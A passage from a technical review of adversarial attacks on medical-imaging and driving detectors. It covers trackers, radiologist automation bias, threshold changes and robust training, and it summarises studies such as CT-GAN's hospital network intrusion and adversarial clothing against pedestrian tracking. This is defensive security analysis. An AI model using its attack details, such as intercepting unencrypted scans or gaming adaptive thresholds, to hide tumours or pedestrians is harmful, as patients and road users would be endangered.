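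Balli and colleagues used localisation ROC analysis to check whether adversarial training had reduced the detector's performance. This analysis plots the share of objects that the detector both detects and locates correctly against its false alarm rate. The curves before and after training were nearly the same and close to those of human observers, with no statistically significant difference in the area under them. This is good evidence that adversarial training need not make a detector worse on ordinary images.

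However, these curves cover clean images only. An attack counted as a success if it moved the program's confidence to any other level, up or down, so a success rate of 7% doesn't mean that the program missed 7% of objects. For example, a change from "certainly present" to the level below counted as a success, even though a product might still report the object.

### How an attacker could reach the pixels

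A scan normally passes from the scanner to a nearby workstation, then over the hospital network to an archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Radiologists' computers and analysis software retrieve it from there. An intruder could alter the scan on the workstation, in transit or in the archive, before the software computes a score.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested one of these routes in a working hospital, with its permission. After cleaning staff opened the doors at night, the researchers connected a small Raspberry Pi computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive. Installation took 30 seconds, and they could then control the device wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which the hospital sent without effective encryption. Within ten minutes they had also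 collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The archive's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not normally encrypt this traffic. The DICOM file format for medical images supports digital signatures, and some suppliers offered them, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use these signatures. Practice may have improved since 2019.

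The demonstrated attack inserts or deletes nodules, again with GANs. To delete a nodule, the program cuts out a small cube around it and fills the space with plausible healthy tissue. A lung cancer model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 found cancer in all ten untouched scans of patients with cancer. After deletion, it found cancer in 4 of 30 such patients, a sensitivity of 13%. The paper's text describes the model as completely fooled, but its detailed results include these four detections.

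Three radiologists who read the same 30 scans without knowing about the attack did no better, finding cancer in two, three and four patients. Deleting a nodule hides it from radiologists as well as the detector, but a radiologist can still find a nodule when added noise has only lowered the detector's score, if they look at the scan in time. The intruder has the same access in both cases, but the sensitivity lost to deleted nodules can't be used to estimate the sensitivity lost to added noise.

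*SAMD* by Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) also addresses network access and analyzes five FDA-cleared devices. Their program extracts the technologies named in a device's public documents, looks up recent security flaws in those technologies, and uses a language model to describe how an attacker might feed the device false data. Only IDx-DR detects disease in images, by checking photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The other four devices recommend insulin doses, measure bone density, assess embryos, and read pulse and breathing rates from video.

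The program selected 22 flaws as relevant to IDx-DR, and the researchers confirmed 17. In one scenario, an intruder exploits a flaw in a compatible image viewer and changes the exposure of a retinal photograph, causing the software to grade the disease incorrectly. Two other language models rated about three-quarters of the IDx-DR scenarios as correct, a lower share than for any other device.

Hallajiyan and colleagues' analysis gives manufacturers a list of weak points to check, including, across the five devices, 14 confirmed flaws that had no fix at the time. They did not attack any of the devices, and their analysis contains no evidence that an altered photograph would lower IDx-DR's score below its threshold.

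### From benchmark losses to an approved sensitivity

Given these losses, an attacker with full knowledge of an unprotected classifier could probably hide many of the cases it normally flags. The number depends on the product's threshold, image processing and patients, so subtracting any of these losses from an approved sensitivity of 94% would be a mistake.

Commercial thresholds can be very different from 0.5. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a certified Korean product whose thresholds were set in advance for a target sensitivity of 99%. When a threshold is chosen to catch nearly every case, most diseased images score further above it, so an attacker has to lower their scores more, though a strong attack may still be able to do this.

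The best threshold also depends on the scanner. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that the best threshold for one mammography product, on the product's own scale, was 16 for Philips machines, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. If a hospital uses one threshold for all three, the same drop in score could cause more missed cancers on one machine than on another, even if the network is equally easy to attack on both.

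Most of the attacked models had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.83 on clean images, so they were generally weaker than a product with a sensitivity of 94%. A better model may score diseased cases further above the threshold, but a better result on clean images doesn't guarantee this. Among Pal and colleagues' atelectasis classifiers, DenseNet had the highest AUC without an attack and the lowest under attack.

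Differences in image processing could protect a product or only make it harder to attack. Zhou, Hao and colleagues shrank their mammograms to 350 by 400 pixels, and noise designed for that size would not fit a full-size file. An attacker on the hospital network would have to alter the original scan so that the change remained after the product resized the image and adjusted its contrast. An attacker who knew those steps could account for them when searching for a change that works. The thyroid attacks rely on the fine texture of ultrasound images, and the journal version of that study warns that they may work differently on other manufacturers' machines.

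It is doubtful that high resolution alone protects a classifier from attack. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) found that a standard model for mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels resisted attacks surprisingly well, and suggests that the resolution made the attack harder. But in the 2021 mammography study, altered images fooled the classifier on 95.5% of the cancers it had flagged when the resolution was higher and 88.4% when it was lower. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model also predicts that more pixels help an attacker. The experiments used different kinds of attack, so neither result establishes whether high resolution would protect a commercial product.

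The same attack can reduce sensitivity by different amounts at two hospitals that start with the same sensitivity, because their case mix differs. Suppose each hospital has 100 patients with cancer, and the software flags 94 of them at a threshold of 0.5. At the first hospital, 80 of the 94 score above 0.9 and the other 14 score between 0.5 and 0.7. At the second, which sees more early cancers, 50 score above 0.9 and 44 score between 0.5 and 0.7. An attack that lowers every score by 0.25 reduces sensitivity to 80% at the first hospital and 50% at the second. A manufacturer would need individual patients' scores to estimate the loss for a real product.

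## Whether the rest of the system makes up for a lowered score

When a detector misses something, the whole system misses it only if nothing else catches it. In a car, tracking software follows each pedestrian from frame to frame and may keep tracking someone the detector has just missed. In a hospital, a radiologist usually reads the scan regardless of the software's output. Some people therefore accept that attacks lower a detector's recall but expect the recall of the whole system to fall much less.

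Let $R_{\text{attack}}$ be the detector's recall under attack, and let $q$ be the share of its misses that the rest of the system misses too. If the rest of the system never discards a correct detection, the share of objects it misses is

$$M = (1 - R_{\text{attack}})\,q$$

As an invented example, suppose an attack cuts a tumour detector's recall from 94% to 41%, and radiologists catch 85% of the tumours that the software misses, so $q$, the share of those tumours that radiologists also miss, is 0.15. The share of all tumours that both miss rises from 0.9% to 8.9%. If radiologists search less carefully when the software reports nothing, and $q$ rises to 0.4, the share reaches 23.6%. The radiologists therefore make up for the detector's lower recall only if $q$ is small and stays small during an attack.

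### How a tracker carries an object across frames

A tracker keeps a record, or track, for each object on the road. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual cycle:

1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts where each tracked object's box will be in the new frame.
2. The tracker matches the detector's new boxes to the predicted ones, usually by how much they overlap.
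3. Each matched box corrects the position and speed stored in its track.
4. The tracker starts a new track only after several detections in a row, and deletes a track after a set number of frames without a match.

One recommendation for video at 30 frames per second is to start a track after 6 frames with a detection and delete it after 60 without one. A tracker with those settings keeps a pedestrian's track for two seconds after the last detection. Some trackers continue to output the predicted position during those two seconds, so the car can still brake for the pedestrian. Others keep the track in memory but output nothing until a new detection matches it.

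Many trackers discard every low-scoring box before matching. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses those boxes in an extra matching step. Its tracker first matches boxes that score above 0.6, the default threshold. It then compares any unmatched track with the low-scoring boxes and accepts one that overlaps the track's predicted position well enough. It deletes the remaining low-scoring boxes as background, so a weak box counts only where the tracker already predicts an object.

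Suppose a detector's score for a pedestrian drops from 0.8 to 0.3 for ten frames under attack, then returns to 0.8. The tracker has a threshold of 0.6 and discards boxes that score below 0.1.

| Frames | Score | Without the extra step | With the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.8 | Reported | Reported |
| 11–20 | 0.3 | Not reported, track held in memory | Reported |
| 21 onwards | 0.8 | Reported again if the box still overlaps the prediction | Reported |

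The extra step prevents the attack from affecting the output, even though the detector's recall at the 0.6 threshold is zero for ten frames. Without it, the pedestrian disappears from the output for a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres.

A very low score in a single frame can undo this protection. *TrackShield* (2026), a study of defences for trackers, explains that ByteTrack matches low-scoring boxes only to tracks that are still active. Once a track has lost its object, only a high-scoring box can revive it. If the pedestrian's score falls to 0.05 in frame 12 and returns to 0.3 in frame 13, the tracker won't report the pedestrian again until the score passes 0.6. It deletes the track after 30 lost frames.

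Low-scoring boxes can't start a track either, so a pedestrian whose score stays at 0.3 from the moment they come into view never gets one. In the infrared walking test by Yong and colleagues, most scores at the longest distances were between 0.1 and 0.3. A tracker that needed 0.5 to start a track would have had many low-scoring boxes there but no track to match them to.

Zhang and colleagues designed the extra step for people who blur or pass behind someone else, and did not test it under attack. On a standard set of pedestrian videos, it cut the number of times the tracker confused one person with another from 291 to 159. On driving footage, the Kalman predictions often failed because the camera moved a lot and the labelled frames were far apart, so the team matched the high-scoring boxes by appearance instead.

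### Attacks that reach the tracker

To erase an object from a tracker that waits 60 frames before dropping it, an attacker has to suppress every detection of the object for two seconds. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at more than 98% per frame, which no attack on a detector had achieved at the time. That figure understates the difficulty, because if failures were independent, an attack that worked on 98.3% of frames would succeed on 60 in a row only about 36% of the time.

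An attack that erases the true box and creates a similar one slightly to the side works much faster than erasing the box alone. The tracker takes the shifted box as the object's new position, calculates a false speed from it, and predicts positions away from the real object. When normal detections return, the real box no longer overlaps the prediction, so the tracker has to start again. On 20 recorded driving clips, altering three frames this way succeeded almost every time, while simply erasing the box succeeded at most about 25% of the time.

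The researchers altered recorded video and did not print any patches. The real object stays missing for only about 6 frames after the attack, during which a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 3 metres. Needless braking seems a more likely result than a collision, because a false track that drifts into the car's lane can last for two seconds. An attacker who can only lower scores can't carry out this attack, because it requires control over where the box lands.

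Other attacks are designed to cause long runs of misses. The training objective for the *AdvSerial* clothing, for example, rewards consecutive missed detections. The clothing succeeded against ByteTrack about 89% of the time, with a median run of about 11 lost frames and a longest run of about 29. ByteTrack's usual 30-frame memory would outlast those runs, but the tracker outputs nothing for a person while they are lost.

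Trackers are also poor at removing large numbers of false boxes. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, attacked detectors feeding four common trackers in a driving simulator. With YOLOv3 as the detector, HOTA, a score that combines detection and identity accuracy, fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. Their attack raises confidence scores, so it is only indirect evidence about lowered ones. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports attacks on newer trackers that carry learned memory between frames. These attacks corrupt the memory or fill it with false objects, cutting HOTA by up to about 30 points.

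### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulated drives

The best evidence for this view comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often a detector missed the sign on each stretch of road. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and deleted its stop-sign detections at the same rates.

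The most successful attack hid the stop sign in 71.2% of cases in tests of the detector alone. But none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the simulated car run a stop sign, in ten runs at each speed tested between 25 and 35 mph. The attacks worked best from far away and failed close up. Under one of them, YOLOv3 still detected the sign 90.4% of the time at 15 to 20 metres. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so the tracker picked up the sign in time for the car to stop.

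The researchers then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. They focused on the stretch between where the detector first detects the sign and where the car must brake, and trained on the image sizes a camera records there. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For YOLOv5 at 35 mph, it rose from 0% to 100%, while the attack's average success against the detector rose only from 41% to 62%. Two attacks with fairly similar effects on recall can therefore differ greatly in how often they cause violations.

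Changing the tracker didn't help much. Across six combinations of tracker settings and braking strength, the redesigned attack caused violations in 98% of runs and the original in 18%. One tracker retained tracks for 40 frames after detections stopped, but this was probably useless because the attack hid the sign at long range, before the tracker could start a track.

Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. An existing adversarial T-shirt, added digitally, led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version led to one in 82%. The table shows the rates for the two newer detectors.

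| Speed | YOLOv3, existing shirt | YOLOv3, redesigned | YOLOv5, existing shirt | YOLOv5, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten runs. The comparison didn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some collisions might have happened without the attack. The simulated car also had no radar or driver to intervene. Even so, the reassuring result for stop signs doesn't extend to people.

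### Commercial cars that remember signs

Many of the same researchers later tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four popular models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them on the roof of a car park, past stop signs and 25 mph signs altered with stickers. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using public detectors.

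Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on detectors they were not designed for.

The researchers suggest that memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars seem to store a sign's location until they pass it, so an attacker must hide it at every moment when the car could memorise it. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds with probability $f_j$ at moment $j$, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

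$$H = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

If a car needs to detect a sign only once as it approaches, an attack that works 80% of the time at each of five moments hides the sign on only 33% of approaches. Using measured success rates at different distances, the researchers estimate that an attack with an average success rate of 56.8% would hide a sign from such a car only 6.6% of the time. For another attack, the rate drops from 87.1% to 45.1%. Multiplying the success rates assumes that the moments are independent, but a sticker that works now will often still work a second later, so the attacks probably hide the sign more often than these figures suggest.

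Memory also doesn't explain the road results very well. The only car that dropped the sign from memory resisted all six attacks, while the only car that the attacks fooled had kept signs in memory for a full minute. Differences between the cars' private networks and the public detectors may matter more. The test speed of 5 mph also helped the cars, because it gave them about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away, compared with under 5 seconds at 25 mph.

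Storing a stop sign's location is an excellent safeguard because the sign won't move. A pedestrian's last known position is soon out of date, and these tests don't show that the cars store pedestrians' positions in the same way.

### Cars that share what they detect

A car might get data about a hidden vehicle from another car. Sending everything would take too much bandwidth, so some systems use confidence to decide what to share. In the system studied in *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each car sends data only for places where its confidence is high or where the receiving car has requested help. The receiving car also gives more weight to data for which the sender's confidence was high.

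A hacked car can exploit both rules. The tested attack leaves obvious objects almost untouched so that the data looks normal. It lowers the combined score of vehicles that the receiver can barely see and raises the score of empty places. The table shows AP after this attack on simulated lidar data, where AP without an attack was 0.91.

| Defence | One attacker | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
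| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA rates cars as trustworthy when their data resemble the other cars' data, so it fails when several attackers send similar data. ROBOSAC searches for a group of cars whose combined detections agree with the receiver's own detections. GLST, the researchers' own defence, combines three comparisons, some of them with the receiver's own data. The attackers in these tests knew the whole model. The results are given as AP, so the loss of recall at a fixed threshold is unknown, but they still show that adding cars can make a detector worse when one of them is hostile.

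An attacker can do harm without lowering any score. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shift a nearby car's reported position by no more than half a metre per frame. The tracker and the software that predicts other drivers' movements turn these small errors into a false lane change. In simulated drives, the attack caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios when it moved a car towards the victim's lane, and raised the risk of collision in 40% of scenarios when it moved an approaching car away. Existing defences caught fewer than 13% of the attacks.

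### Comparing the outputs of two models

If an attack fools one network more than another, their disagreement could give it away. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object instead of drawing a box. If the two produce $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ objects, and $K$ of these agree in place and label, their consistency score simplifies to

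$$C = \frac{2K}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

The system flags an image as attacked if $C$ falls below a set value. On 1,000 street images, the best pairs of models separated clean from attacked images with an area under the ROC curve of 99.9%. The two models in each of these pairs had similar designs. The attack transferred easily from one model to the other but produced different errors in each.

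An adaptive attacker who tried to make both models wrong in the same way raised the average consistency from 0.1 to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images. The area under the curve was still 0.95, which is good resistance, although the attack altered the whole image and caused errors everywhere.

Hiding one person might barely change $C$. Suppose a street contains ten objects and both models normally find all of them. If an attack hides one pedestrian from the detector alone, $C$ is 18/19, or about 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If it hides the pedestrian from both models, $C$ is 1. Chen and colleagues also found that weaker changes to the image were harder to detect, which favours an attacker who lowers the score to just below the operating threshold.

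Flagging a frame as attacked doesn't restore the missed pedestrian detection. The car would have to slow down or use other sensors, and it couldn't do that often. At 30 frames per second, a check that wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

### Radiologists who see the wrong output

In medicine, the harm from a lowered score depends on how the hospital uses the output. If an attack suppresses a triage alert, the scan stays in the normal queue and a radiologist still reads it. This may delay the reading by an hour or two, which can be serious with a brain bleed, but the bleed is still visible in the image.

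Radiologists should find attacked cases easier than the software's ordinary misses, which are usually faint or unusual tumours that people also find hard. The exception is when the attacker has erased the tumour from the image, as Zhou and colleagues did.

Wrong output influences the reader who is supposed to catch it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read 90 chest X-rays for possible lung cancer. The radiologists read them once without AI and then three times with invented AI results, which wrongly cleared four of the patients who needed follow-up. They missed 2.7% of those cases without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when shown the wrong result.

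The radiologists did best when the supposed AI program drew a box around each region it flagged as suspicious, and worst when it drew no boxes and they believed the hospital would keep the AI result on file. The study is small, and the session without AI always came first. But its four cases closely resemble what an attack would produce, because the cancer was visible to radiologists and the software reported nothing. In the formula for $M$, $q$ rises from about 0.03 to between 0.2 and 0.33.

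Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a rating for each mammogram that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Some of the wrong suggestions were too high and others too low, so these percentages are not sensitivities.

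A missing mark can mislead readers, just as a wrong rating can. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers assess 60 cases with computer marks and 19 others assess the same cases without them. They deliberately included many cancers the computer had marked wrongly or not at all. Readers with the marks had lower average sensitivity, and the gap was widest for cancers the computer had failed to mark correctly.

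None of these experiments tested a triage program whose only output is an alert. A radiologist who has learned to expect alerts might read a scan less carefully when none appears, but that effect could well be smaller than that of an explicit "no cancer" result.

Some products have no human reader to compensate for a lowered score. IDx-DR, a retinal screening program, gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. FDA authorised it in 2018 and said that patients with a negative result should be screened again in 12 months. If an attacker lowers the score of a diseased eye below the threshold, $q$ is 1 until someone examines the patient for another reason.

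### When an attack lasts long enough

Adversarial clothing works for as long as someone wears it, so a tracker can't depend on the attack ending. Suppose a camera can first detect a pedestrian at 60 metres, and a car at 50 km/h must start braking at 15 metres. The attack then has to last a little over three seconds, or about 97 frames, though it doesn't have to succeed in every frame.

The rule for starting a track may even help the attacker. Manufacturers require several detections so that the car doesn't brake for signposts, but this can turn a large loss of recall into a nearly complete one. If a tracker needs six detections in a row and the clothing cuts recall to 25% per frame, the chance of getting them within 97 frames is only about 2%, assuming independent frames. At 60% recall, it is about 86%. A tracker that needed only one detection would almost certainly report the pedestrian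 at either recall, but it would also pass on every false alarm.

A short attack is much less dangerous if the car is already tracking the object. The lidar detectors in *ATLAS* recovered almost immediately when the attack stopped, and ByteTrack can maintain a track through a drop in score as long as the detector still outputs low-scoring boxes. In vehicles, the rest of the system can therefore make up for a lowered score during brief attacks on objects the car has already seen, and for signs whose location it has stored. It can't do so for a pedestrian whose score is low from first sight, unless the car has another sensor that the attack doesn't affect.

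Running the same software again on an altered scan won't help, because the scan is still altered. The best safeguard is a radiologist who searches the whole image before seeing the software's result. That radiologist's sensitivity does not depend on the confidence score, however long the attack lasts. A hospital that uses software to shorten or replace this search saves time but loses some of this protection.

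## Whether a new threshold or a guarantee can restore the claim

On the fourth view, a manufacturer that cannot rely on trackers or radiologists to make up for an attack can change the claim itself. "94% sensitivity" might become "at least 80% sensitivity, however an attacker alters the scan, as long as no pixel changes by more than 2 brightness levels". The product must meet the new figure without raising too many false alarms. The manufacturer might achieve this by lowering the threshold, training the network to resist attacks, or proving a limit on how far such attacks can lower the scores.

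### The false alarms that a lower threshold adds

If an attack lowers the score of every diseased scan by at most $d$, a product that runs at a threshold of $t-d$ still flags every diseased scan that scored $t$ or more before the attack. Its sensitivity under attack is then at least the published figure. But the product also flags more healthy patients at the lower threshold, and the ROC curve shows how many more.

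A hospital that runs Annalise's brain-scan program at a threshold of 0.060162 could switch to the lowest published threshold, 0.014372. That would keep sensitivity at 93.9% under an attack that divides scores by about 4.2. In 1,000 scans, 50 of which show bleeds, false alarms would rise from about 34 to about 100. A hospital already using 0.014372 has no lower published threshold to switch to.

An invented classifier shows how the cost grows with the strength of the attack. Suppose its raw sums (the totals it converts into scores) follow two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy scans and one for diseased scans. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 90%. The attack lowers the raw sum of every diseased scan by $d$, measured in standard deviations. To keep sensitivity at 94%, the manufacturer must lower the threshold by $d$ as well, and the share of healthy scans flagged becomes

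$$\Phi(d - 1.28)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Drop in raw sum, $d$ | Sensitivity at the old threshold | Healthy scans flagged when sensitivity is kept at 94% | False alarms per 1,000 scans, 50 of them diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 10% | 95 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 22% | 206 |
| 1 | 71% | 39% | 370 |
| 2 | 33% | 76% | 726 |
| 3 | 7% | 96% | 909 |

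Although this is a good classifier, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.98, lowering the threshold can make up for only a weak attack. At $d = 2$, the product would flag three-quarters of healthy patients, even when no one was attacking it.

An attacker who knows the new threshold will keep altering the image until the score falls below it. Lowering the threshold helps only if the attacker uses up the perturbation budget first.

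### Objects with no candidate left

Lowering the threshold does not recover an object if the detector has no box on it. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, measured how often this happens when only the background changes. They cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds that were not designed to fool a detector, and ran five detectors at a threshold of 0.25. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector.

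They then checked whether each object still had a candidate, with any score, that overlapped it by at least 0.5. The table groups the pairings into fifths by how strongly the object is associated with that type of scene.

| Match between object and background | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in average score where a candidate remained |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
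| Second | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Strongest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

On the least suitable backgrounds, more than a fifth of the candidates disappeared, while the rest kept nearly the same scores. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but a large gap remained even at thresholds near zero. By contrast, a threshold of 0.1 recovered about 93% of the misses that Liang and colleagues' patches caused in Grounding DINO Tiny.

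The score column covers only objects that had a candidate both before and after the change. If the software discards boxes below some very low score, an object whose score fell that far counts as having lost its candidate. That may exaggerate the contrast, but it doesn't matter to users, who couldn't run a product at a threshold that low.

Pasting could also have left visible traces that confused the detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in unaltered photographs, where detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical scenes than in the middle group. An attacker who can choose where to stand or park might be able to exploit this without printing anything, though the researchers did not test it.

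Retraining helped where lowering the threshold could not. Adding about 11,000 altered images to the YOLO26M detector's training set reduced its misses on ordinary photographs by 9% to 22%.

### Thresholds that follow the conditions

Hospitals sometimes have to change a threshold even without an attack. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, tested a commercial program on mammograms from a UK screening service. The program flagged 48% of the women at the threshold set in advance and 13% at a threshold chosen for that site. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the share flagged, so each software version needed its own threshold.

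The hospital could notice that problem because the total number of flags changed. An attack on a few positive scans would be much harder to notice. If 10,000 women include 60 with cancer (an invented figure) and the program normally flags 13% of them all, hiding all 60 cancers lowers that share only to about 12.4%.

Recent methods adjust the threshold automatically. Becker and colleagues train a small second network on the detector's internal features. It uses one unlabelled image to predict the detector's recall, precision and false alarms at every threshold under current conditions, and the system picks the threshold with the best predicted balance. On a mixture of clean and artificially degraded photographs, recall was 56.6% with this method and 51.2% with a threshold set on clean images. False alarms rose from 0.148 to 0.327 per image, or about five more false boxes per second at 30 frames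 per second.

Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user state how many false alarms, $\lambda$, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability $p$ that each box is a real object, and the system keeps the box if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = 10$ keeps every box with an estimated probability of at least 9.1%. In fog, about 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real, so the estimates were nearly half too low even without an attack.

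Neither team reports a test against an attacker, who would have a new target. If the system computes its threshold $t(x')$ from the altered image $x'$, the attacker can minimise

$$s(x') - t(x')$$

and gain as much from raising the threshold as from lowering the score. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.2 in a pixelated image, for which the best threshold in Becker and colleagues' tests was about 0.05. An attacker who makes the second network treat the image as clean hides the pedestrian without touching that score.

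To prevent adaptation from reducing recall on any image, the manufacturer can allow the system to lower the threshold below its approved value but never raise it above that value. The system would then still report every box that it would have reported at the approved threshold. An attacker could still drive the threshold down to cause many false alarms, but a lower limit on the threshold would contain them.

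Adaptation may not respond to a patch at all. Becker and colleagues' second network takes the average and maximum of features over the whole image, and they trained it on changes that affect the entire picture, such as blur and noise. A patch on one pedestrian might therefore barely change the network's prediction.

Periodic recalibration has a similar weakness. Suppose a hospital resets its threshold every month to keep the share of flagged scans constant. An intruder who raises the scores of many healthy scans will cause the hospital to raise the threshold, and some scans showing real cancers will then fall below it, even though the intruder never altered them. The hospital can avoid this by recalibrating on a protected set of signed scans with known diagnoses.

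### Training on altered images

Robust training is meant to keep attacks from lowering the score. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared different attacks for use in adversarial training. They took detectors already trained on COCO, trained them further on altered images from VOC2007, another photograph collection, and tested them against several attacks.

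The table shows mean AP for YOLOv3. OSFD disrupts the detector's internal features and causes errors of every kind. EBAD and CAA mainly make the detector assign the wrong class, and their columns use the strongest settings tested.

| Further training on | No attack | OSFD | EBAD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| Unaltered images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
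| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 |

The mixture did well against all three attacks and lowered AP without an attack by less than three points. Diluting the altered images with ordinary ones did more harm than good. When only a quarter of the training images came from CAA, rather than all of them, AP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0, while AP without an attack rose by only about two points.

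These results probably overstate how robust the trained detectors are. Winter and colleagues appear to have computed the test attacks against the original detector rather than the retrained one. The detector trained on OSFD had a slightly higher AP under a weak version of CAA (73.9) than on unaltered images (73.5), which suggests that the altered images no longer targeted it. The benchmark also excludes patches, and it contains no attack designed to make objects vanish, because no recent one had public code. So although the benchmark supports mixing attacks during training, it provides no recall figure for a restated claim.

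*ARMOR* describes a training method that needs fewer images. The detector detects cars in aerial pictures of one street, with 780 images for training and 63 for testing. During training, the researchers blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes and placed patches of random pixels on the cars, then mixed the full pictures back in so that the detector wouldn't mistake backgrounds for cars. To test each trained detector, they used full knowledge of it to design a patch for the car's roof.

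An average score $\bar s$ limits recall in both directions. Recall cannot exceed $\bar s/t$, as the lung-nodule example showed. Since no score exceeds 1, recall also cannot be lower than

$$R_{\text{attack}}(t) \ge \frac{\bar s - t}{1 - t}$$

The last column of the table applies these limits at a threshold of 0.5.

| Training | Average score under attack | AP under attack | Possible recall at 0.5 |
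|---|---|---|---|
| Street images only | 0.11 | 0.27 | at most 22% |
| Street images with simulated weather | 0.14 | 0.95 | at most 28% |
| ARMOR | 0.62 | 0.97 | at least 24% |

ARMOR's AP is barely higher than that of a detector trained with simulated weather. At a threshold of 0.5, that detector misses at least 72% of the cars, while ARMOR may find most of them. If ARMOR's scores follow a bell curve with the reported spread of 0.20, its recall is about 73%.

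The same two columns indicate that the second detector still ranks nearly all the cars above everything else, so a much lower threshold would recover most of them with few false alarms, at least on this street. The first detector has lost this ranking, and changing the threshold will not restore it.

ARMOR's margin over the threshold is also small. A stronger version of the attack, which started from a random pattern, lowered ARMOR's average score to 0.48, which could mean a recall anywhere from 0% to 96% at a threshold of 0.5. ARMOR's robust training also led to lower scores on unattacked cars in motion-blurred images, which averaged 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary further training.

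Medical defences have a worse record. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt five published defences and designed an attack for each. One defence flags a scan if the network's internal values look abnormal. The researchers added a term to the attack's objective that kept those values close to the average for clean scans, and accuracy fell from 90.4% under the original attack to 4%. Another defence averages the answers of several networks. The researchers computed a change to the scan for each network, averaged the changes, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

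Across the classification tests, accuracy ended between 0% and 22.9%. The one defence with 0% accuracy also had a sensitivity of 0%, but the other accuracy figures don't measure how many diseased scans the networks missed. For two of the five defences, Levy and colleagues had to substitute a different network because the original design performed poorly on their clean data, so those results are weaker evidence. Two of the defences included adversarial training, and one of these fell to 0% accuracy.

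The researchers recommend digital signatures and better network security for hospitals instead. Robust training can still be worthwhile, but a manufacturer that relies on it can report only how its product performed against the attacks tested.

### A minimum derived from how fast the score can change

A guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has tried. Suppose a mathematician proves that the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the image:

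$$|s(x') - s(x)| \le L\,\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

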